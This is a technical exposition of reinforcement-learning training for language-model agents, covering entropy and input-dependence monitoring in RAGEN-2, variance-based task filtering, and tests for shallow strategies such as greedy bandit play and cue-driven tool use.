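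Entropy normally declines as an agent learns, because the agent becomes more confident. *What Broke & Why* treats a steady slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of impending collapse. In the dark-room experiments, that threshold would have misclassified both an improving agent and the collapsed ones. One agent's entropy fell to 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The collapsed agents' entropy climbed back to between 0.39 and 0.52 while they continued to fail every task.

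Combining signals works better than relying on one. *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents that use tools for 75 turns or more, counts a sustained fall in entropy as premature collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. It then restores a saved version of the agent and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

Wang combined three conditions: entropy had declined, the agent predicted its observations with at least 95% accuracy, and its episodes ran to at least 95% of the maximum length. This rule detected all three held-out collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. It does not cover some 8B agents that collapsed in a different way, without running to the maximum length.

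A sudden rise in entropy can be a warning too. In RAGEN, entropy rose rapidly or changed erratically as reasoning degraded during GRPO training on Bandit and Sokoban, whereas it declined steadily in the more successful FrozenLake run. Li and colleagues found a repeating cycle in agents trained on household tasks and WebShop, in which entropy fell, rose sharply, subsided and then rose again.

They explain the rise by noting that successful and failed trajectories in these tasks often have similar representations inside the model. An update that makes a failure less probable can therefore also make similar successes less probable, and the lost probability goes to other, often worse, text.

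Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 trajectories at different points in training. During the surges in entropy, the agents repeated more sentences and more often selected product attributes that did not exist on the page. The second measure roughly counts hallucinated thoughts, although it covers what the agent selected rather than everything it wrote in its reasoning. A surge in entropy is therefore a good time to read some trajectories.

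### Template collapse

Steady entropy can hide a different failure. Thoughts may vary because the prompts differ or because the model samples different words for the same prompt, and the usual entropy measure covers only the second kind of variation. In RAGEN-2, Wang and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity from information theory:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $Z$ is a thought and $X$ is its prompt, meaning everything in the agent's context when the thought starts, including earlier turns. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of thoughts across all prompts. The conditional entropy, $H(Z \mid X)$, is the variety that remains when the prompt is fixed. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures input dependence, or how well one can tell from a thought which prompt produced it.

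Suppose there are four equally common Sokoban positions. One agent has a separate description for each position and always uses it. Its thoughts are equally divided among four descriptions, so their entropy, $H(Z)$, is 2 bits. The position fully determines the thought, so the mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is also 2 bits and the conditional entropy, $H(Z \mid X)$, is 0. Another agent has four stock plans and picks one with equal probability, whatever the position. Its $H(Z)$ is also 2 bits, but $I(X;Z)$ is 0 and $H(Z \mid X)$ is 2 bits. Anyone who tracked only the conditional entropy would think the second agent was doing better, even though its plans have nothing to do with the position.

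The second agent has template collapse. It is one of four regimes in RAGEN-2:

| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High conditional entropy | Diverse reasoning: thoughts vary between attempts and depend on the prompt | Template collapse: thoughts vary between attempts but would suit any prompt |
| Low conditional entropy | Compressed reasoning: each prompt gets nearly the same thought every time, but different prompts get different thoughts | Low-entropy collapse: every prompt gets nearly the same thought |

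Late in RAGEN's Bandit training, the agent kept saying in its thoughts that it would pick Dragon. This resembles low-entropy collapse, which an ordinary entropy monitor might catch. Template collapse is harder to notice because two attempts at the same task still look different.

Templates can reduce input dependence even when the agent uses them only some of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if an agent draws a fraction $\alpha$ of its thoughts from templates that do not depend on the prompt, its input dependence is at most $(1-\alpha)$ times its original value. If 30% of its thoughts are templates, at most 70% of the input dependence remains.

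The identity also shows why raising entropy does not reliably increase input dependence. If the variety within each prompt grows by 0.5 bits and the total variety grows by only 0.3 bits, input dependence falls by 0.2 bits. In RAGEN-2, changing the entropy bonus or the KL penalty affected entropy more than input dependence.

### Scoring every thought against every prompt

Exact mutual information is out of reach for long texts, so RAGEN-2 estimates it with a matching test. The model takes each thought and calculates how probable that thought would have been after every prompt in the batch. If the thought's own prompt gives the highest probability, the thought counts as a match. With $P$ prompts and $G$ thoughts for each, the share of matches is

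$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, i = \arg\max_j L_{i,k,j} \Big], \qquad L_{i,k,j} = \log p_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$$

where $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th thought written for prompt $i$. RAGEN-2 calls this share retrieval accuracy.

This invented example has one thought for each of three Sokoban positions. The box is above the player in A, to the left in B and to the right in C. The numbers are log-probabilities, so the one closest to zero is the highest probability.

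| Thought | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A: "The box is above me, so I push up" | **−12** | −16 | −17 |
| From B: "The box is on my left, so I push left" | −15 | **−11** | −14 |
| From C: "I will push the box to the target" | −9 | **−8** | −9 |

The thoughts from A and B match their own prompts. The thought from C would suit any position but is most probable after B. Retrieval accuracy is therefore two out of three, or 67%, compared with a chance level of 33%.

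A score means little without the number of prompts, because the chance level depends on it. Chance is 1/64, or 1.56%, with 64 prompts, but 12.5% with the eight prompts in each of RAGEN-2's main training batches.

Retrieval accuracy ignores how clearly the right prompt wins. A second kind of estimate uses the margin, by comparing a thought's probability after its own prompt with its average probability over all the prompts:

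$$L_{i,k,i} - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j} e^{L_{i,k,j}}$$

This gives 1.07 for the thought from A, 1.03 for the one from B and −0.45 for the generic one from C, an average of 0.55. The maximum with three prompts is log 3, or about 1.10, and zero means the thoughts carry no information about their prompts.

RAGEN-2's preferred version divides each difference by the number of tokens in the thought, rescales it by how much scores vary, and smooths the result over recent steps. Dividing by length gives the shorter of two thoughts a higher score when both identify their prompts equally well. Thoughts tend to shrink during training, so this could hide part of a real decline. Retrieval accuracy is therefore worth logging too, since length doesn't affect it.

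The test requires extra scoring, but no second model or new attempts. With eight prompts, 16 attempts at each, and one thought taken from each attempt, there are 128 thoughts to score against all eight prompts. That makes 1,024 pairs, of which only 128 occur in ordinary training. If this takes too much compute, a developer could run the test only every ten or twenty cycles.

### How well input dependence predicts success

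Wang and colleagues mainly tested the measure on Qwen2.5-3B. When they trained without the filter, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Their other estimates of input dependence also fell. Format validity could not replace these measures, because some runs had near-perfect validity but low input dependence.

They then compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter strengths. One version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. (A rank correlation is +1 if two measures put the runs in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

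Input dependence is clearly the better measure, but its correlation with success, +0.39, is only moderate. Squaring it gives 0.15, so differences in input dependence account for about 15% of the variation in how the runs rank on success, compared with at most 2% for entropy. Wang and colleagues stress that entropy's correlation has the wrong sign, but its weakness is the bigger problem, because a developer could simply read lower entropy as slightly better news.

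Reward variance, which takes no extra compute to measure, had a correlation of 0.63 with task reward in the same paper. That correlation makes it look more useful than it is. When an agent rarely succeeds, as in most of the Sokoban runs, a few more successes raise both the mean and the variance of the reward, so the two would rise together regardless of what happened to the reasoning.

A set of Sokoban experiments with different sampling and filter settings shows how loose the link with success can be. Wang and colleagues measured input dependence at the step where each run was most successful:

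| Setting | Peak success | Input dependence at the peak | Success later fell below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.17 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.84 | No |
| Top-k 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.89 | No |
| Min-p 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | No |
| Filter by length | 0.16 | 0.91 | Yes |

The min-p 0.2 setting had the highest success and one of the lowest scores for input dependence. Filtering by length produced the highest input dependence and the lowest success, and that run later collapsed. A high input dependence score at the best point in training therefore did not guarantee a good agent or stable training.

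Across the seven sampling settings in the full results, the rank correlation between input dependence and peak success is about −0.07. Excluding the min-p 0.2 run raises it to +0.49. Seven runs are too few to overturn the larger comparison, but they show how much a single run can change the correlation.

In another Sokoban experiment, training on half of the attempts at each prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the score for input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The input dependence scores are hard to interpret because the same results include a score of 1.80. Retrieval accuracy can't exceed 1, so at least that score must come from a different version of the measure.

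Wang and colleagues presented RAGEN-2 at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. All of this evidence comes from the team that designed the measure. An independent test on larger agents would be more persuasive than further results from the same games. For now, a drop in input dependence is a good reason to read the agent's thoughts, but not enough to discard a run that is otherwise improving.

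### What the score leaves open

A low score can be harmless. If the box is above the player in two positions, "the box is above me" is the right thought for both, so the matching test can't distinguish the two positions. The score also changes with the mix of prompts in the batch. Developers can avoid both problems by running the test throughout training on a fixed set of prompts that clearly call for different thoughts.

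A high score can also be misleading. In later turns, the input includes the agent's own earlier thoughts, so an agent that keeps repeating its phrases from turn one may write thoughts that are easy to match to their inputs, even if it has stopped reading the grid. RAGEN-2 includes versions of the measure that use only the first turn, which rules this out.

The score also doesn't depend on whether a thought is true. Imagine an agent that always confuses left and right, so it writes "the box is on my left" when the box is on the right, and "the box is on my right" when it is on the left. You can always tell the box's position from these thoughts, even though they are false. Because the same model does the scoring, it assigns each false thought a high probability after the prompts that produced it. Retrieval accuracy could therefore be 100% even if every thought about the box were hallucinated.

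The thoughts may also have no effect on what the agent does. An agent could copy the grid into every thought, earn a perfect score, and still make the move it would have made without the thought. Nothing logged during ordinary training would show this.

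## Why near-equal rewards make reasoning generic, and how filtering helps

RAGEN-2 traces template collapse to tasks where every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The rewards then have little effect on training, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus act as strongly as before, so the thoughts drift towards text that is fluent and varied but would suit any task.

Zhai and Wang (2026), who study the cost of training agents with GRPO, report that, typically, every attempt gets the same reward in around 40% of groups.

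### Why the task gradient shrinks

The task gradient is the part of an update that comes from the rewards. For one attempt at a task $x$, let $A$ be its reward minus the average reward for that task. Let $s$ be the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make the attempt more probable (formally, the gradient of its log-probability). The task gradient averages the product of the two over all attempts:

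$$g_{\mathrm{task}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[A\,s]$$

Wang and colleagues prove that this gradient must be small when the rewards are close together:

1. Pick any direction $u$ of length 1. The gradient extends along it by $u \cdot g_{\mathrm{task}} = \mathbb{E}[A\,(u \cdot s)]$.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares. The length along $u$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(u \cdot s)^2]}$.
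3. The average of $A$ is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[A^2]$ is simply the variance of the rewards.
4. The part of $s$ that lies along $u$ can't be longer than $s$ itself, so $\mathbb{E}[(u \cdot s)^2]$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$.
5. This holds for every direction, including that of the gradient itself, which gives a limit on its full length:

$$\|g_{\mathrm{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]}$$

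If the variance falls from 5 to 0.05, the limit falls to a tenth of its former value. If the variance is zero, so is the task gradient. A high variance allows a large gradient but does not guarantee one.

GRPO complicates this result because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the first square root. Suppose an agent fails a Sokoban puzzle 16 times, scoring −1.0 in eight attempts and −0.9 in the other eight because it made one move fewer. GRPO gives these attempts advantages of −1 and +1, the same advantages they would get if half had solved the puzzle. The task gradient need not be small, but it mostly reflects a wasted move. Wang and colleagues prove a related result, that randomness in the rewards can make GRPO's updates noisier when the variance is low.

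### Regularisers or noise?

Wang and colleagues also measured the two forces. They sorted starting positions into six equal groups by reward variance and calculated each group's gradients separately. An example script in *Gradient Analysis Plotting*, a guide to RAGEN's software, does this for a Sokoban agent at steps 1, 51 and 101. The script uses 128 positions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 2,048 attempts, which is 16 times as many as in an ordinary training batch.

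Under both PPO and GRPO, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. The task gradient was also much larger. In *RAGEN-v2*, the version of the paper on the project's website, Wang, Gui and colleagues plot it on a scale that runs to 24 for PPO and 9 for GRPO, while their scale for the KL and entropy terms stops at 0.1.

The KL and entropy terms could therefore outweigh the rewards only if the task gradient almost disappeared. The paper is inconsistent about whether this happens. Wang and colleagues write in the text that the gradient nearly vanishes in the lowest groups, but in the chart's caption that "substantial task gradients persist" there and carry almost no useful signal.

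If the caption is right, noise is a more likely cause of template collapse than the KL and entropy terms. Noise has no consistent direction, but it still moves the parameters. In a simple model of this drift, Wang and colleagues show that the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 random steps move the parameters about ten times as far as one. Random changes seem more likely to damage a language model's ability to read a grid than to improve it.

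Two other results in the paper are also evidence against the idea that the KL and entropy terms erase the connection between thought and task. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent close enough to the reference model has about the same input dependence as that model. The KL penalty pulls the agent towards the reference model, whose outputs presumably depend on the prompt, so it should help preserve input dependence. In their training curves, runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a stabiliser kept their input dependence, while the baseline run lost it.

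Low reward variance can do harm under either explanation, so the decision to filter depends little on which one is correct. The difference does matter for someone who hopes to prevent template collapse just by reducing the KL and entropy weights.

### Training on one quarter of the tasks

A more direct experiment changed which tasks the agent learned from. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban with eight starting positions per cycle and 16 attempts at each. They ranked the positions by reward variance and ran the training four times, each time updating the model on only one quarter of the ranking:

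| Positions used | Reward variance | Success | Input dependence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Input dependence falls steadily from the top row to the bottom. Wang and colleagues write that success does too, but it is 0.3 points higher in the lowest quarter than in the third. That is only one or two puzzles if they used their standard test of 512, so the difference is probably chance. The main difference is between the upper and lower halves, as we would expect from the variances, which are nearly the same in the third and lowest quarters.

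Training on the highest quarter also gave a better result than training on all eight positions, which reached 12.9%, so discarding three quarters of the data evidently didn't hurt and may have helped.

Wang and colleagues regard the experiment as direct causal evidence for their account. It shows that the choice of positions matters. But solving a Sokoban puzzle is worth about 11 points, so a reward variance near zero means that the agent either solved the puzzle every time or, far more often at this level of skill, never did. An agent that trains only on such puzzles has almost no successes to learn from, so it would do badly regardless of the KL and entropy terms. The decline in input dependence is better evidence, because a lack of successes would not obviously make thoughts more generic.

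### The filter, worked on five tasks

The remedy in RAGEN-2, called SNR-Aware Filtering (for signal-to-noise ratio), removes low-variance tasks from each update. It has one main setting, ρ, which is usually 0.9:

1. Make several attempts at each task and calculate the variance of their rewards.
2. Rank the tasks from the highest variance to the lowest.
3. Add up the variances from the top until the sum reaches ρ times the total.
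4. Update the model only on the tasks counted so far, and ignore the rest until the next cycle.

The filter needs at least two attempts per task, but no second model and no extra attempts. Here is how it would treat five tasks with invented variances:

| Task | Variance | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | Keep |
| B | 3.0 | 8.0 | Keep |
| C | 1.5 | 9.5 | Keep |
| D | 0.4 | 9.9 | Drop |
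| E | 0.1 | 10.0 | Drop |

The total is 10, so the filter stops once the running sum reaches 9, at task C. Tasks D and E then contribute nothing to the update, not even through the KL penalty or the entropy bonus.

The setting of 0.9 refers to 90% of the variance, not 90% of the tasks. In one set of Sokoban runs, the filter kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight. It keeps fewer as training continues and more tasks produce identical rewards.

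The filter compares tasks only with each other. If all five variances were 100 times smaller, it would still keep A, B and C, even though none would offer much to learn from. Wang and colleagues write that the filter can reject a whole batch when the signal is weak. This doesn't follow from the formula, so it must depend on additional rules in the software. In RAGEN's *DeepCoder Experiment Runs*, for example, the settings for the 0.9 filter exclude tasks with zero variance before ranking.

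### RAGEN's earlier filter and DAPO

In the first RAGEN paper, Wang and colleagues used a simpler filter. They ranked tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards, which gives the same order, and kept a fixed share, by default the top 25%. The default would keep only A of the five tasks above. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse in performance from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The filter helped less with GRPO, and less in WebShop, where the rewards already varied a lot.

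RAGEN's full method also dropped the KL penalty and relaxed PPO's clipping to let training make a promising token up to 28% more probable instead of 20%. Each change helped on its own. The benefit from dropping the KL penalty supports the idea that the penalty does harm, although the paper did not measure input dependence.

Both of these changes came from DAPO, a training method that Yu and colleagues published in 2025. DAPO also has a filter, but it drops tasks only when their rewards are all equal, so it would keep all five tasks in the example. Wang and colleagues describe this filter as equivalent to setting ρ just below 1. Adding the RAGEN-2 filter to DAPO raised Sokoban success from 16.2% to 21.3% and FrozenLake success from 66.8% to 68.9%. Tasks with a little reward variance may therefore be worth dropping too, though the FrozenLake gain is small.

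In RAGEN-2, Wang and colleagues report that keeping a share of the variance worked better than keeping a fixed share of the tasks in four environments. The Sokoban runs compared earlier, with different sampling and filter settings, do not support this. The 0.9 filter peaked at 38%, against 44% for keeping the top half of the tasks and 45% for keeping every task with at least a fifth of the highest variance. (The paper lists these as sampling settings. But the results for "top-p 1.0" and "top-p 0.9" are identical to those for no filter and for the variance filter, so they are probably filter settings.)

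In the same experiments, keeping only the tasks with the lowest variance reached 29%, compared with 44% for the highest-variance tasks and 17% with no filter. The signal-to-noise account does not predict this improvement over no filter. Either the results vary a lot from run to run, or smaller updates help regardless of which tasks they contain. Filters based on entropy, length or total reward all did worse than the variance filter, and all of those runs eventually collapsed.

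### Gains and failures

The main comparison covers several training methods, models and tasks. Besides Sokoban and FrozenLake, it includes mathematics problems with repeated attempts and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, with the peak success rate in percent, first without the filter and then with it:

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown |
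|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. A task with low reward variance already has little effect on its updates, which may be why the filter changed so little.

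Across all models and methods, the filter improved 30 of 40 results, left two unchanged and lowered eight. Only the FrozenLake drop with GRPO exceeded 1.2 points. Many of the gains are also too small to mean much, because with 512 test tasks a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about two points.

The gains in Sokoban are harder to dismiss. The filter raised the half-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3% to 26.2% and a 3B Llama model's from 24.4% to 43.2%. The 7B model gained less, rising from 42.4% to 47.3%. In FrozenLake, a 3B model that takes images as input improved from 19.5% to 79.0%.

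The size of the gain is uncertain even in the best-known case. The paper's main table shows a gain of 16.0 points for the 3B model with PPO in Sokoban, but two of its other tables show gains of 8.0 and 10.7 points for the same model, task and batch shape.

One of those tables shows that using more starting positions can help as much as filtering. Every run used 128 attempts per cycle. With eight positions and 16 attempts at each, success was 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it. With 128 positions and one attempt at each, success reached the same 23.6% without the filter. With 32 positions and four attempts at each, the filter raised success from 24.2% to 27.4%. A developer who uses PPO should therefore try more varied starting positions before crediting the filter with an improvement.

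Filtering shortened training steps by 26% to 41% because fewer attempts entered the update. However, the agent still had to make all the attempts first, and Zhai and Wang note that these attempts use most of the resources in agent training.

### When filtering should help

Filtering can only help if some tasks offer a much stronger signal than others. Wang and colleagues suggest checking this with a single batch by calculating the reward variance for each task, then dividing the standard deviation of those variances by their mean. For the five invented tasks, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 1.8, so the ratio is about 0.9. If all five had the same variance, the ratio would be zero.

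They report the ratio for three settings:

| Setting | Ratio | Change from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 14B | 1.29 | +4.6 points |
| Sokoban, 3B | 1.16 | +3.2 points |
| FrozenLake, 3B, GRPO | 0.33 | −5.0 points |

(The FrozenLake loss is −5.0 here and −3.0 in the main comparison because the batches had different shapes.)

The idea is sensible and the check takes no extra work, but three settings can't establish a threshold. Only one of them has a low ratio, and that one also differs from the others in its task. Its reward variances reach 0.76, but eight attempts with rewards of 0 or 1 can't have a variance above 0.29, so the run must have used some other reward. Its 32 tasks also have such similar variances that a 0.9 filter would drop only about six. Losing a fifth of the data seems unlikely to cause a five-point drop by itself.

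Wang and colleagues also tested the filter under different levels of randomness by making the ice in FrozenLake increasingly slippery. The filter had a clear advantage when 0% to 50% of the movement was random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%.

We would expect this if the variance came from luck rather than from differences between attempts. In the bandit game, an even simpler case, an agent that always picks Dragon still gets rewards with a variance of 0.19. The filter would treat that variance as a signal even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

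The theory in RAGEN-2 does not solve this problem. One of its theorems shows that the signal-to-noise ratio is at most $\sqrt{G}$ times the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of the noise, where $G$ is the number of attempts. But the variation in the rewards includes the noise, so with 16 attempts this limit is never below 4, even if the rewards are pure luck and the true ratio is zero. In a game of chance, a developer could repeat the same sequence of actions several times to measure how much of the variance in rewards is due to luck.

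### What the filter discards

The filter drops tasks the agent always fails as well as those it always solves, even though a task it always fails may be the one it most needs to learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strong filtering may narrow exploration and recommend adjusting ρ for each task.

Agents can solve some of those failed tasks with help. *P^2O* (2026) adds optimised instructions to the prompts of hard mathematics problems instead of discarding the problems. Among problems where every attempt had scored the same, the average reward variance rose from zero to 0.12, and 202 groups of attempts that had failed completely now included at least one success. These were not agent tasks, but the same idea could apply to a Sokoban puzzle, for example by starting the agent closer to the solution. It would be worth keeping a list of the tasks that the filter drops repeatedly.

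Outside evidence supports the filter's premise better than its effect on reasoning. Zhai and Wang confirm that many groups provide no signal, but they address wasted computation, not whether thoughts depend on the task. The experiments on input dependence come from the team that designed the filter.

The filter also doesn't evaluate the thoughts. If one attempt at a Sokoban position succeeds despite a false claim about the box and the rest fail, the filter ranks that position above one where every attempt failed, and training still reinforces the false claim along with the rest of the successful attempt.

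## Testing whether a trained agent's strategy is shallow

After training, a developer can test whether an agent's strategy is shallow without reading its thoughts. The developer changes the task so that a general strategy would still work but a shallow one would fail, then counts how often the agent succeeds.

### Three ways to change the task

The developer can change how the task looks, change the rule that a habit relies on, or make the problem bigger:

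| Change | Example | General strategy | Shallow strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sokoban shows walls, boxes and targets as different letters, and the instructions explain them | Solves about as many puzzles as before | Fails if the habit depends on the old symbols |
| Rule | WebShop stops listing the right product first | Finds the right product further down | Still buys the first result |
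| Size | The Sokoban grid grows from six-by-six to eight-by-eight, with two boxes instead of one | Solves fewer puzzles, but only because they are harder | Solves almost none, because the learned moves no longer fit |

No single change to the test exposes every shallow strategy. An agent that always moves sideways twice and then up, without reading the grid, would do just as well if the grid used new symbols. To expose this strategy, the developer would have to put the box where that sequence fails.

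Changing the rule is the most direct test, but the developer first has to guess which pattern the agent exploits. The agent must also be able to see the change.

### RAGEN's agents with and without thoughts

In RAGEN, Wang and colleagues also trained otherwise identical agents without thoughts, which are a useful control. If the thoughts contain a general strategy, the agent that writes them should do better on changed tasks than the one that doesn't.

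They trained one pair of agents on Bandit and another on Sokoban. These are the success rates in percent:

| Test | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 100 | 81.25 |
| Reversed Bandit | 67.58 | 56.25 |
| Sokoban | 21.48 | 20.73 |
| Sokoban, new symbols | 18.75 | 26.17 |
| Large Sokoban | 2.34 | 2.73 |
| FrozenLake, after training on Sokoban | 19.92 | 19.53 |

The Bandit test already changes one surface feature of the task, the names of the arms. The agents chose between Teacher and Engineer in training, and between Librarian and Trader in the test. Engineer and Trader were the risky arms with the higher average reward. An agent that had only memorised "Engineer" would have to guess and score about 50%. Both agents scored much higher, and the one with thoughts scored 100%.

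In the reversed Bandit, the safer-sounding profession is the better choice. The scores for this version probably come from agents trained on reversed rewards from the start, so the reversal probably isn't a change of rule in the sense of the table above. The game has only one turn, so an agent trained on the normal rewards would get no sign that they had changed. If it always picked Trader, it would score 100% in the normal game and 0% in the reversed one, not 67.58%. If the agents did train on reversed rewards, the scores show that thoughts helped an agent learn a counterintuitive association and apply it to new names, but not that it could drop an old habit.

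The Bandit test also uses only one new pair of names. Repeating the same question 256 times measures how reliably the agent prefers Trader to Librarian, but gives little evidence of how the agent would choose between another pair, such as Nurse and Gambler.

### How much of this is noise?

Wang and colleagues tested each agent on 256 prompts. If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and it makes $n$ independent attempts, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. For a success rate of about 21%, that is

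$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{256}} \approx 0.05$$

or plus or minus 5 percentage points. The uncertainty in the difference between two such agents is larger, about 7 points, because both rates are uncertain.

In ordinary Sokoban, the agents solved 55 and 53 puzzles. This difference is too small to show that one agent is better. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 23,000 attempts by each agent.

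With new symbols, the agent without thoughts solved 67 puzzles and the agent with thoughts solved 48. The difference of 7.4 percentage points is borderline, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 14.6. The table also includes four comparisons on grid games, and the chance that at least one of four would look significant by luck is almost one in five.

The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs. In another RAGEN experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only how they divided the attempts among starting positions, and the score with new symbols ranged from 19.5% to 25.4%. A 7-point gap between two single runs is not much larger than that 5.9-point range.

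A developer can learn more from the same 256 puzzles by comparing the agents puzzle by puzzle. If both agents had solved 40 puzzles in common, 27 others would have been solved only without thoughts and 8 only with them. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. If they had solved only 10 in common, the counts would be 57 and 38, and the result would still be borderline.

In large Sokoban, the agents solved 6 and 7 puzzles. With both so close to zero, the test can't distinguish them.

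The control therefore shows a clear effect of thoughts only on Bandit, where they helped. On the grid games, there is no good evidence that they helped or hurt. There is also no good evidence that the agent with thoughts relied on the old symbols, since its drop from 21.48% to 18.75% is well within the noise.

### Greedy agents

A longer bandit game is a better test of habits, because the agent can see the results of its choices and adjust. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models 50 turns to find the best of 5, 10 or 20 buttons. Before each turn, the model saw its earlier choices and rewards. They tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, at first without any training on the game.

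The models were greedy: they kept choosing the best button they had found so far instead of trying others. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten turns. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about 25% of ten buttons.

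This behaviour also depended on how the task was worded. When the game used numbered arms instead of coloured buttons, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the ten options. A general exploration strategy should not depend on whether an option is called "green" or "3".

The smallest model also copied the most frequent action in its history. To measure this, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random choices and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The 2B model picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. The researchers excluded cases where this action was also the best one so far, so the history always contained a better option.

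The third weakness was a gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to apply a standard method, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which gives untried buttons priority and scores each of the others by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer tries. In one of their examples, a button with an average of 1.13 after three tries scores 1.13 + √(1/3), or about 1.71.

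The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model still chose the greedy button in 58% of cases and the right one in only 21%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 89% instead of 87% and 64% instead of 58%.) Choices that were both greedy and right counted as right, so the greedy choices came from turns when some buttons were still untried. In those turns, the model chose a button it had already tried, even though its calculations had correctly identified an untried one.

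Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, with these results for the 2B model:

- After 30,000 updates, it tried 12 percentage points more of the ten buttons. At 10,000 updates it had tried fewer than before training, so an early test would have given the opposite impression.
- In histories with up to ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time instead of 70%. With many more repetitions, it still copied heavily.
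- With an extra reward of 1 for each new button, it tried about 70% of the buttons, compared with 50% after ordinary training.
- In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75. It reached only 0.45 if the prompt did not list the legal moves.

The paper also says that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But it measured that gap directly only in the 27B model, and its training results are for the two smaller models.

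Thoughts were important in this game. After training without them, the 2B model barely matched the untrained model that wrote them. This agrees with RAGEN's Bandit result, although here the agent had to learn from a history, not just from names.

The model had these habits before reinforcement learning, which weakened them. Developers should therefore run the same tests on the original model before blaming training for a shallow strategy.

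### Search agents that follow the wrong cue

Reinforcement learning can also create a shallow habit that the original model doesn't have. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python code. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a line that looked like a label from a web index, to every factual question.

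They then put that cue on mathematics problems, where searching is pointless. On simple word problems, the trained model's search rate rose from 0.9% without the cue to 40.1% with it. The untrained model almost never searched, with or without the cue. A model trained on the same questions without the cue searched only 1.5% of the time when the cue was present. The habit must therefore have come from training with the cue, not from the cue's wording alone.

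The agent's accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4% without the cue and 83.0% with it. It could search unnecessarily, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Counting only correct answers would not have revealed this habit, so counting actions as well is useful.

The habit did not always form. With another cue, needless searches on harder mathematics problems rose by 21.7 points when the cue appeared only on factual questions and by about 12 points when that association held 80% or 90% of the time, but they did not rise when it held 70% of the time. Cues that suggested programming did not make the agent use Python on factual questions.

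Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to skill. They think an agent links a cue to a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well. Over the training run, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy in mathematics stayed below about 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, because programming cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The skill explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from two tools and one short, 30-step training run for each cue. If it is right, developers should look for shortcuts in the tasks the agent does best.

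Subtracting 0.5 for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the effect.

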